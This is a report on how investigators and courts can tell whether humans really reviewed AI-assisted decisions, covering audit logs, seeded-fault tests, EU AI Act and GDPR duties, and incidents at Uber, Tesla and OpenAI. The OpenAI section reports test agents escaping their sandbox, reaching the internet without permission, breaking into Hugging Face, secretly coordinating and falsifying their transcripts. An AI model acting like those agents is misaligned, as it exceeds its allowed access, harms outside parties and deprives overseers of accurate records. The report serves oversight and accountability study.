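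In one comparison, 30% of the briefs had an error. When Lijo told the reviewing model the true rate, every review included at least one lookup and no error got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups on average and none at all in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Across all versions of this test, the model corrected the error in all 20 reviews in which it had looked up a line that exposed it, and missed the error in 16 reviews in which it hadn't.

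For these AI reviewers, the lookups completely explained the misses. People are likely to be less predictable, since a recruiter can open a CV and still miss the relevant line. Lijo states that the experiment provides no direct evidence about human reviewers. The experiment also used a single model with the costs written into its instructions. Still, the result illustrates why an unopened document is stronger evidence than an opened one. It is also a reason to check who opened the documents, because an AI agent using a recruiter's account could leave a log showing that every document was opened when no person had seen any of them.

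The investigator must also decide which material a proper review required. The Cigna dispute is partly about this. ProPublica's sources complain that doctors never saw the patient's records, while the company describes a review of the claim and the policy. A complete log of opened documents would show which of these the doctors saw, but not whether they should have seen the patient's records.

### Planting known errors

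An employer that wants better evidence can test its reviewers. Ghanem's July 2026 paper lists indicators for this, and most also apply to hiring. The paper reports no experiment of its own, so the indicators are proposals.

| Indicator in Ghanem's paper | How an employer could use it |
| --- | --- |
| Unaided catch rate on seeded faults | Test whether recruiters can spot a bad ranking from the CV alone |
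| Catch rate on seeded faults over time | Check whether recruiters catch fewer after six months of mostly correct rankings |
| Override rate against measured machine error rate | Investigate if recruiters override 0.2% of rankings and auditors find errors in 5% |
| Share of decisions with a judgement recorded before the machine's, and the disagreement rate | Hide the ranking until the recruiter has recorded her own view |
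| Median review time against the time available, and length of the queue | Look for days on which the queue left too little time |
| Time to halt in exercises | Measure how long the letters keep going out after someone presses "stop" in a drill |

A seeded fault is a known error placed among real cases. For example, an auditor could add 20 invented applications from strong candidates and have the software rank them near the bottom. If the recruiter catches 14 of these errors, her catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 46% to 88%. With 200 faults and the same catch rate, the interval narrows to between 63% and 76%, but few employers could add 200 fake applications to a queue unnoticed.

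This is the most direct evidence of effectiveness available, because the auditor knows the right answer. But it is evidence about the recruiter's work in general and can't establish whether she paid attention to a particular application.

The result also depends on how hard the errors are to find. In Lijo's experiment, the reviewing model caught 89% of the errors that gave one of the three companies a figure belonging to another, because the same number then appeared twice in the brief. For the other kinds of error, it caught between 44% and 67%. An employer could easily get a flattering score by planting only obvious errors.

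Ghanem's paper offers a way to check for this, using a ratio:

share of the machine's own errors that the reviewer misses / share of the seeded faults that she misses

A ratio of 1 means she is as good at finding real errors as planted ones. If she misses 20% of the planted errors but 60% of the software's real errors, the ratio is 3, and the seeded test makes her look much better than she is. This can happen when whatever led the software to make an error also makes the error plausible to people. To calculate the ratio, the auditor needs a set of real errors found without the recruiter's help.

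Planting faults also gives the recruiter more reason to look carefully, because it makes errors more frequent, for example by raising the share of wrong rankings from 1% to 10%. That may be good for applicants. Ghanem cites research in which experts became complacent because an automated system was reliably right, and recovered when its reliability varied. But the catch rate then measures how well the recruiter does when errors are frequent, and she may do worse if the tests stop.

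The list of seeded cases has to stay secret, and the auditor should replace the cases regularly because reviewers will learn to recognise them. The auditor can also send a hash of the list to an outsider before the test begins, so that the employer can't claim afterwards that the faults nobody caught were never part of the test. The employer's hiring statistics should exclude the invented applicants.

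### Judging before the machine does, and judging again

A recruiter who sees the ranking first may just look for reasons to agree with it. To avoid this, the software can show her the CV, have her record "invite" or "reject", and only then display the ranking. The log then contains her initial view, when the ranking appeared, and her final decision. If she recorded "reject" before seeing the ranking and then confirms it, she at least formed that opinion independently of the ranking. Ghanem cites experiments in which this order reduced over-reliance, but treats its effect on errors shared by people and machines as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

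High agreement is easy to misread here. Suppose the software rejects 350 of 400 applicants. A recruiter who writes "reject" every time without reading anything will agree with it in 87.5% of cases. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

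For this recruiter, both agreement figures are 87.5%, so kappa is 0. The investigator would see that her recorded views contain no independent information about the applicants.

The procedure takes time, and a recruiter can defeat it by looking up the ranking in another window. An employer might therefore have the software apply it to a random tenth of applications, selected only as she opens them, so that she can't prepare for it.

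In a blind second review, another recruiter assesses some of the same applications without seeing the ranking or the first decision. Someone other than the first recruiter should draw the sample at random. If the second recruiter would have invited many of the people the first rejected, that could be a sign of careless review or of normal disagreement.

Careful people disagree more than expected, even about facts. In the default judgment study, research assistants worked independently with written guidelines to answer questions such as whether the evidence supported the claimed debt. They agreed on that question 92% of the time, but most files were in order, so they would often have agreed by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.50. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 across the five requirements for which the researchers could calculate it. The researchers collected three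 independent assessments of each file and used the majority view as the right answer.

An employer could do the same with a sample of applications. Choosing whom to interview is more subjective than checking a debt, so two good recruiters will probably disagree more often. The first recruiter's decisions should count against her only if she disagrees with the blind reviewers clearly more often than they disagree with each other. If the sample is random, the blind reviews also provide the independent error rate needed to interpret her override rate.

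### Gaming the measures

Once people know that a number affects their job or their employer's legal position, they will try to improve the number. If recruiters leave applications open just to reach a 90-second minimum, an investigator might notice that most reviews last 91 to 95 seconds, or that nobody scrolled through a six-page CV. But if scrolling were also required, recruiters would scroll without reading.

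Managers can also push review times down. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Cigna tracked every minute its staff doctors spent on these decisions. Debby Day, who worked there for nearly 15 years, said her bosses cared more about speed than being right. She was catching errors in the files, such as the wrong body part or a mother listed as the patient instead of her baby, and they told her to work faster. This is one former employee's account. If it is accurate, the log would have recorded her careful work as poor performance, and an investigator who saw only the average times wouldn't know that the company had set a target.

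Targets for overrides distort the record in a similar way. According to internal documents described by HEALTH CARE un-covered, naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, aimed in 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the software projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Such a target in effect caps overrides, so a low override rate is no evidence that the software was right. A minimum quota also distorts the record, because a recruiter who has to override 5% of rankings can move an applicant from place 380 to 379 and count that as an override. The investigator should count only overrides that changed what happened to the applicant, look for clusters of overrides at the end of the month, and ask for any written or unwritten targets.

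Written reasons used to be a fairly good sign that someone had reviewed the case, because a specific reason took some knowledge of it. Even before generative AI, though, reviewers didn't always write their own. In a passage of the article reposted by PNHP, an American doctors' group, Day said that Cigna's doctors could copy denial wording that a nurse had prepared. Language models now make this much easier. A model can read a CV and produce a sensible, specific reason for rejecting the applicant in seconds, without any recruiter opening the file. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI.

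The wording of a reason may also reveal little about what the reviewer checked. In another version of Lijo's test, the AI reviewer had instructions to treat claims about the error rate as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then looked nothing up. A recruiter can likewise write "ranking checked against CV" without opening the CV.

The software can record whether the recruiter typed a reason, pasted it or accepted a suggestion, and keep the suggested text. These records won't show whether someone retyped a suggestion from another screen. A manager or auditor could instead pick a few decisions at random the same afternoon, give the recruiter the CVs without her recorded reasons, and ask her to explain what she decided. She may not remember every applicant, but she should be able to find the part of the CV her reason was based on.

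## Reconstructing who was responsible after an incident

An incident inquiry starts with one harmful result and works backwards to the people who could have prevented it. If the woman's rejection was discriminatory, the inquiry must cover more than how carefully the recruiter reviewed her application, because the vendor's engineers, the manager who set the recruiter's workload and whoever configured the letters may all have had a chance to prevent it.

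### From preserved records to an explanation

An investigator can work in this order:

1. **Preserve the system and its logs.** Before anyone fixes the fault, copy the software version, its settings, the permission tables and the logs. Record a hash of each copy and the name of the person who made it. A hold on deletion protects the logs, but it doesn't stop the vendor from replacing version 3.2 with version 3.3, and without version 3.2 nobody can run the woman's CV through the same software again.
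2. **Align the clocks.** Compare each system's clock with a common reference, and note how uncertain the comparison is.
3. **Merge the sources into one timeline.** Keep each entry's origin and original time next to the corrected time, so that someone else can check the correction.
4. **Mark each point where a person could have acted.** Count only the points at which someone had the information, authority, working controls and time to intervene.
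5. **Compare the timeline with the documented oversight.** Use the technical documentation, the instructions for use and the staff assignments as they stood that day. A mismatch may mean that people ignored the procedure, or that the procedure never described how they really worked.
6. **Test rival explanations.** For each one, work out what other records should contain if it is true, and look for them before choosing.

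The last step is easy to skip because a tidy timeline already looks like an explanation. In the detailed record of the woman's case, the recruiter agreed with the rejection after 25 seconds without opening the CV. Several explanations fit these entries, of which carelessness is only the most obvious.

| Explanation | What else the investigator should find | Who would mainly be responsible |
| --- | --- | --- |
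| The recruiter was careless | Colleagues with the same workload took longer and opened the CVs | The recruiter |
| She had too little time | Everyone's reviews were short that day, and the queue was unusually long | The employer |
| The screen hid the problem | The CV was several clicks away or failed to load, and other recruiters missed similar errors | The vendor |
| Someone else used her account | The login came from another computer, or she was out of the building | The other user, and whoever tolerated shared passwords |

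More than one of these may be true. A careless recruiter can also have too little time.

### A clock error of 20 seconds

Suppose the software is holding 40 rejection letters for a final check. A recruiter overrides the hold and sends them. The vendor's server has also issued a warning that the software may have misread the dates on the applicants' CVs. The warning is in the vendor's log and the override is in the employer's.

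| Event | Time in the log | Error of that clock | Corrected time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The vendor's server sends the warning | 14:10:20 | 20 seconds slow | 14:10:40 |
| The recruiter overrides the hold | 14:10:35 | None | 14:10:35 |

The recruiter sent the letters five seconds before the warning existed, but the uncorrected times make it appear that she received the warning and sent them anyway 15 seconds later.

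To find the error, the investigator can compare the times that both systems logged for the same event. Suppose the employer's system requested a ranking at 14:02:00, and the vendor's server logged the request as arriving at 14:01:40. If the request took less than a second, the vendor's clock was about 20 seconds slow. She should repeat the comparison with an event after 14:10, because clocks drift and a server may have reset its clock in between.

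The corrected times are five seconds apart, so the order is certain only if their combined error is less than five seconds. She can rely on the order if she knows each time to within one second. But if the vendor's clock might be off by another ten seconds either way, she can't tell which event came first and should say so in her report.

Even if the warning came first, the recruiter may not have seen it, since the server could have sent it to a screen she didn't have open. The vendor could avoid most of this uncertainty by including the number of the last warning displayed to the user in each override entry. The order would then not depend on the clocks.

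### Monitoring and reporting under Articles 72 and 73

Post-market monitoring data can also show what a provider knew before an incident. Article 72 requires the provider to collect, document and analyse these data actively and systematically throughout the system's lifetime. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

Suppose the vendor received data in March 2028 showing that 31 of a customer's 40 overrides had moved up applicants with career breaks. If an analyst read it, the vendor had a chance to act six months before the software ranked the woman's application. If nobody read it, the vendor may have failed to do the analysis Article 72 requires. The timeline should therefore include when the data arrived, who opened it and what they did next.

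Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the member state where they occurred. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
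- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition includes indirect consequences, so an intervening human decision doesn't necessarily remove the duty to report. If the recruiter followed a discriminatory ranking, the software may still have led indirectly to the infringement.

The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. For a death, suspicion of a link is enough. The final deadline ranges from 2 to 15 days, according to the law firm Jones Walker's summary of the Commission's draft guidance.

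| Incident | Latest report after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it |
| --- | --- |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The provider can submit an incomplete report within these periods and complete it later, including the timeline. In the hiring case, the dispute would probably be about when the 15 days began. The vendor could argue that a complaint is only an allegation, and that it became aware of an infringement only when its own analysis confirmed one. That argument is weaker if the vendor could have checked the ranking in an afternoon.

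After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Article 73(6) requires it to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, the vendor might want to retrain version 3.2 without the factor "gap in employment" to see whether the bias disappears. It should do this on a copy, because if it overwrites the original, nobody else can reproduce the woman's ranking.

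This duty is narrower than a general ban on changes. It applies to the provider, so it doesn't directly stop the employer from changing its own settings. It refers to investigations that alter the system, and a provider could argue that a scheduled update isn't an investigation. The paragraph also doesn't expressly require the provider to wait for permission after informing the authorities.

Other provisions make an unaltered copy more valuable. Under Article 77, a public body that enforces equality law can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether there was an infringement, it can ask the authority to arrange a technical test of the system. But under Article 79, an authority that finds a breach in a system presenting a risk must require the vendor to correct it within 15 working days at most. If the vendor does so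 without keeping the old version, a later test would examine different software.

The start date of Article 73 is less clear than that of the oversight duties. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, the Act's original date. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus has postponed the main duties for those systems, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

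On 26 September 2025, the European Commission published a reporting template and draft guidance on Article 73. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it yet.

### Tempe: where the operator was looking, and what Uber had decided

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but doesn't decide legal liability, reported on the crash in November 2019.

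The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's data. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds it detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system to wait one second at that point, so that the car would not react violently to false alarms. The audible alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

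Nobody can respond usefully to an alert in 0.2 seconds. To have a realistic chance of intervening, Vasquez needed to be watching the road, but the cabin video showed her looking down for most of the last six seconds. The video didn't show what she was looking at, but records from the streaming service Hulu showed that a television programme had been playing on her account until about the time of the crash. She told investigators that she had been watching the car's display. Her defence later maintained that she had only been listening to the programme and had been reading work messages.

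The streaming record was evidence that a device had played the programme, but not that Vasquez had watched it. The NTSB considered it together with the video and concluded that her phone had distracted her. This was a reasonable inference, and whichever account is correct, she had failed to watch the road.

The second-by-second data covered none of Uber's earlier decisions. In 2017, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. It recorded cabin video of its operators, which could have revealed inattention before the crash, but rarely reviewed it. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

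In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The NTSB and the prosecutors were answering different questions, and a company can contribute to an accident without being criminally liable. Still, the most detailed data was about Vasquez, who had the least control over how Uber had designed the test.

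### *Benavides v. Tesla*: data that Tesla said it couldn't find

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the two sides first had to establish what data existed. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

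The car had sent crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash. Tesla said for years that it couldn't find this data. An expert working for the plaintiffs then recovered evidence of it from the car's Autopilot computer, and Tesla found a copy on its own servers. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data, but Tesla denied this and blamed mistakes. If the expert hadn't recovered the evidence from the car, the court might never have learned that the servers still held a copy.

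The data helped establish that Autopilot was on and that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the speed the system had set. Tesla argued that this made him solely responsible. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, had monitored their attention poorly and had encouraged them to rely on it too much.

More precise pedal data couldn't have resolved that dispute. The driving recorder required by UN Regulation No. 157 logs when a driver overrides the system by accelerating, but such an entry doesn't establish that the driver meant to take over. McGee may have pressed the pedal while still expecting the car to brake for obstacles.

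On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. These percentages reflect the jury's judgement of the driver's conduct and Tesla's choices, and nobody could have calculated them from the crash data. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, leaving Tesla to pursue an appeal.

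### The Hugging Face intrusion: how OpenAI traced it to its own agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Three days later, an alert led OpenAI staff to one of their own evaluations, but at first they had no indication that it was connected to the attack.

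OpenAI's staff found the company's connection to the attack on 20 July by comparing records with Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack. Its investigation had also turned up the address of an OpenAI server and the storage account that the agents had used. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights this exchange as how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible.

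OpenAI's report also makes it possible to mark several points at which people could have acted.

| Date | What staff had found | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | Agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no intervention |
| 27 June | An alert led to an evaluation whose agents were using an internal software store as a message board | On-call staff advised that it wasn't necessary to stop the run |
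| 5 and 6 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to the store | They took it offline, preserved its storage and rebuilt it with new restrictions |
| 7 July | The new restrictions were in place | OpenAI resumed the security evaluations |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | An alert reported unusual activity | Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |

Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, yet OpenAI reports that on 5 and 6 July the board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. The report leaves open whether the on-call staff had the authority to stop the run, what they told their managers, and who approved the restart on 7 July. An investigator could not answer these questions from the agents' logs and would need staff messages and duty rosters.

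Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing warnings and failing to act on them. OpenAI says, more mildly, that in hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The two accounts agree on the order of events but differ on what staff should have understood at the time.

OpenAI also states that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may be true, but an alert does not guarantee that anyone will intervene. On 27 June, staff received an alert, investigated it and let the run continue.

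### What the outside investigators could and couldn't establish

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They received no payment, but used free computing credits worth roughly $400,000.

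OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators could request data but had no direct access to the company's infrastructure records. They also could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a sensible safety measure, but it prevented them from testing how the model would have behaved in other conditions.

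The agreed scope also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation worked. The independent evidence therefore mainly covers what the agents did, and the public account of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided comes largely from OpenAI.

**Missing records.** By their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, step-by-step records of an agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether the set was complete, Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. The results suggested that the transcripts covered only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the test and estimated the coverage at about 30%. It then provided a much larger set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In the combined set of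 about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action and estimated that they had just over 90% of the activity. They did not learn that agents had successfully falsified entries until they had this larger set.

The transcripts included approximate start and end times but not the times of individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, such as in a website's reply, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one by one, and estimating each from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was wrong by about nine hours. This is accurate enough to reconstruct a four-day sequence, but it would usually be too imprecise to determine whether a warning came five seconds before an override.

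At least 96 transcripts contained falsified entries, in which the recorded command or its result didn't match what the agent had run. The cases the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out better forgeries, or that agents deleted messages from the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. These findings could both be true if those logs differed from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. Neither report settles whether they did, so anyone relying on OpenAI's statement would need to ask which logs it covers.

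Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents involved. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another failed to make clear that an act it described was malicious and deceptive. The investigators checked samples by hand, but they acknowledge that other errors probably remain and that they might not have detected deliberate deception.

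At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an external process ended them but don't know why. OpenAI's list of key events doesn't include the stop. Neither report contains evidence that a person halted the attack, although the sudden drop in activity could suggest it to someone who saw nothing else.

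A LessWrong commenter, responding to a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, criticised the terms of access and called for access like the NTSB's and for editorial independence. The comparison is fair, because the NTSB can compel companies to provide evidence and publishes its own conclusions. Wijk and colleagues say they knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing choices, but they stand by their conclusions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, which could take weeks or months.

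### Decisions made before the first log entry

OpenAI's choice of tests may matter as much as anything its staff did in July. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and some of those may have been impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI considers them a significant reason why agents began searching for ways out. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards it uses in its products, to measure what the models could do. An investigator who began with the first message on the board would miss the people who chose the tasks and approved these conditions.

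The same problem arises in the hiring case. For each point at which the recruiter could have intervened, the investigator should find out who decided what would be available to her.

| What the recruiter may have lacked | Who probably decided this | Where to look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information, such as the full CV on her screen | The vendor's designers | Design records and usability tests |
| Authority to keep an applicant in | The employer's managers | Staff assignments and the permission history |
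| Enough time | The employer's managers | Staffing plans, budget requests and forecasts of applications |
| A control that worked | The vendor, or whoever at the employer changed it | Test reports and the settings history |

It would be unfair to blame everyone whose decision contributed to the harm. A manager who refused to hire a second recruiter when 40 applications arrived each week may have made a reasonable choice. Refusing again would be harder to defend if 400 were arriving each week and the recruiter had told him she could no longer read the CVs. The investigator has to judge each decision by what the person knew at the time and what their duties were.

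A harmful result does not prove that someone broke the AI Act. Under Article 82, a high-risk system can comply with the Act and still present a risk, in which case the authority can require measures. Similarly, the manager may have followed every written rule on oversight and still left the recruiter too little time.

Companies usually record that they hired someone, but the only evidence of a refusal to hire may be an email or two people's memories of a meeting. If the recruiter says she asked for help and the manager denies it, the result may depend on which side has to prove its account.

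## When the record is missing or disputed in court

If the recruiter and her manager contradict each other and no document settles the point, the court applies the burden of proof, the rule about which side loses when a fact remains unproven. Who bears the burden in the woman's case depends on which law she relies on.

Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it handles personal data lawfully. In a December 2023 judgment about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, concluded from this principle that the agency had to prove its security measures were appropriate. By the same reasoning, an employer that says a recruiter made a hiring decision should have to prove it, though the Court doesn't appear to have ruled on that point.

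Under EU discrimination law, a claimant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer then has to prove that there was none. But most of the facts the claimant needs are in the employer's files. Galina Meister, a software developer whom a German company had rejected twice, wanted to know whether it had hired someone else and on what criteria. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that she had no right to this information, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything among the facts suggesting discrimination.

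### Legal tests of human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows them only where they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An employer can avoid these limits if a recruiter played a large enough part in the decision, but the article doesn't specify how large.

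The most influential answer comes from the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018 and still use. California's privacy agency has a similar test in its rules on automated decision-making, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. Under the California rules, if a business's reviewers fail the test, its software counts as replacing the human decision, and applicants gain rights to notice, to access and, with exceptions, to opt out. The last column applies both tests to the detailed record of the woman's rejection.

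| Element | European guidelines | California | The recruiter's record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | The reviewer can change the decision | The same | She could remove an applicant from the rejection list |
| Competence | She is competent to change it | She knows how to interpret and use the output | Her training records would have to show this |
| Material | She considers all the relevant data | She analyses the output and other relevant information | Doubtful, since she never opened the CV |
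| Documentation | The organisation records the degree and stage of human involvement in its impact assessment | Not part of the definition | The record itself covers this decision |

An impact assessment describes how the organisation plans to make decisions. An employer could follow the guidelines' advice on documentation and still have no evidence about any particular applicant.

The guidelines are stricter about a review that someone requests after an automated decision. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the reviewer should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person has added. A recruiter who reopened the woman's application after a complaint but only looked at the ranking again would not meet that standard.

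Article 22 may apply even when a reviewer has full authority. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if what happens to the person mainly depends on it. According to a Dutch government letter to parliament, this applies even if a human takes the final decision. If recruiters nearly always follow the ranking, the vendor that calculates it could therefore fall under Article 22 too. To rebut this, the companies would need records from many cases showing that recruiters do depart from the ranking.

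The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tried to make the test more practical. Its *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) announced its guidance on human intervention. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the draft guidance required reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use that authority when warranted.

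Article 22 could still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing it from an individual right to a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. This proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments already in force. A draft compromise among the member states appears to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that welcomes the deletion.

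### Uber's review team in Kraków

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs. In one, Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud, without speaking to them first. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber argued that software only flagged suspected fraud, and that two members of a risk team then decided under internal protocols. The employer in the hiring case makes essentially the same argument.

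Uber won on this point in the lower court but lost on appeal. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the company claimed that staff in Kraków had manually investigated every case, but it did not show that their work was much more than symbolic. The appeal court had no examples or figures for cases where the team had contacted a driver after the initial block and used that conversation to decide whether to make it permanent. It therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, according to Fountain Court (2023), a note by a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer.

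The court only had to find that Uber hadn't substantiated its claim that people in Kraków had looked at the cases, not that nobody had. Internal protocols are evidence that review was possible. To prove that it took place, Uber could have produced the reviewers' notes on these drivers. A count of the cases in which the team had cleared a driver the software had flagged would have helped even more.

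The drivers also won access to information about the software. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the judgments, reports that the companies had to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight at an aggregate level. The court accepted that the companies had trade secrets to protect, but did not accept that this justified withholding everything. It refused one driver's request.

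Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

In a much larger, ongoing dispute, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 on 21 August 2026 over incidents between 2018 and 2022, after a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French data protection authority, CNIL, gives the reason as a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in both temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says that most suspensions for suspected fraud were brief, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext.

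Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final decision by 8 October 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The 2023 judgments mainly show what proof is insufficient. The appeal may show what a court accepts as sufficient if Uber can produce records of people reviewing the permanent deactivations.

### How an applicant can get the record

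The woman's simplest route is an access request under Article 15 of the GDPR. The employer normally has one month to respond, or three if the request is complex, and usually can't charge her. She is entitled to a copy of her personal data, which should include her ranking and the recruiter's decision.

She can also learn something about who looked at her file. In *Pankki S* (2023), a customer of a Finnish bank who also worked there wanted to know which colleagues had viewed his account. The Court of Justice held that he could find out from the log when and why they had viewed it. He could obtain their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and only after the bank had taken the employees' own rights into account. The woman could therefore probably learn that someone opened her application at 14:28:40, but not that it was employee 4471. The time may be enough for a first check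 of the employer's story.

Article 15(1)(h) also gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. The agency could tell her how different data about her would have changed the result, but a complex formula wouldn't be enough because she couldn't understand it. If a company claims that the answer contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

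Applied to the ranking software, this could produce a sentence like "without the gap in employment, you would have ranked 12th", which would explain the ranking but give no information about the recruiter.

The Amsterdam court limited the right in Article 15(1)(h) to solely automated decisions. An employer can therefore refuse to explain its software by claiming that a recruiter decided, even though the applicant may need that explanation to show that the recruiter only followed the software. Metikoš criticises the court's reading and prefers that of the Austrian data protection authority, which granted such a request in 2020 although the decision wasn't fully automated. *Dun & Bradstreet* concerned an automated decision, so it doesn't settle whether the right also covers partly automated ones. Until that is settled, a court should at least require evidence of the recruiter's involvement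 before it accepts this ground for refusal.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of most kinds of Annex III system. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the decision. An employer that answers "our recruiter considered the ranking and the full CV" has committed itself to a statement that a log can disprove.

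But Article 86 doesn't entitle her to the log itself, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Like the duty to report serious incidents, it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

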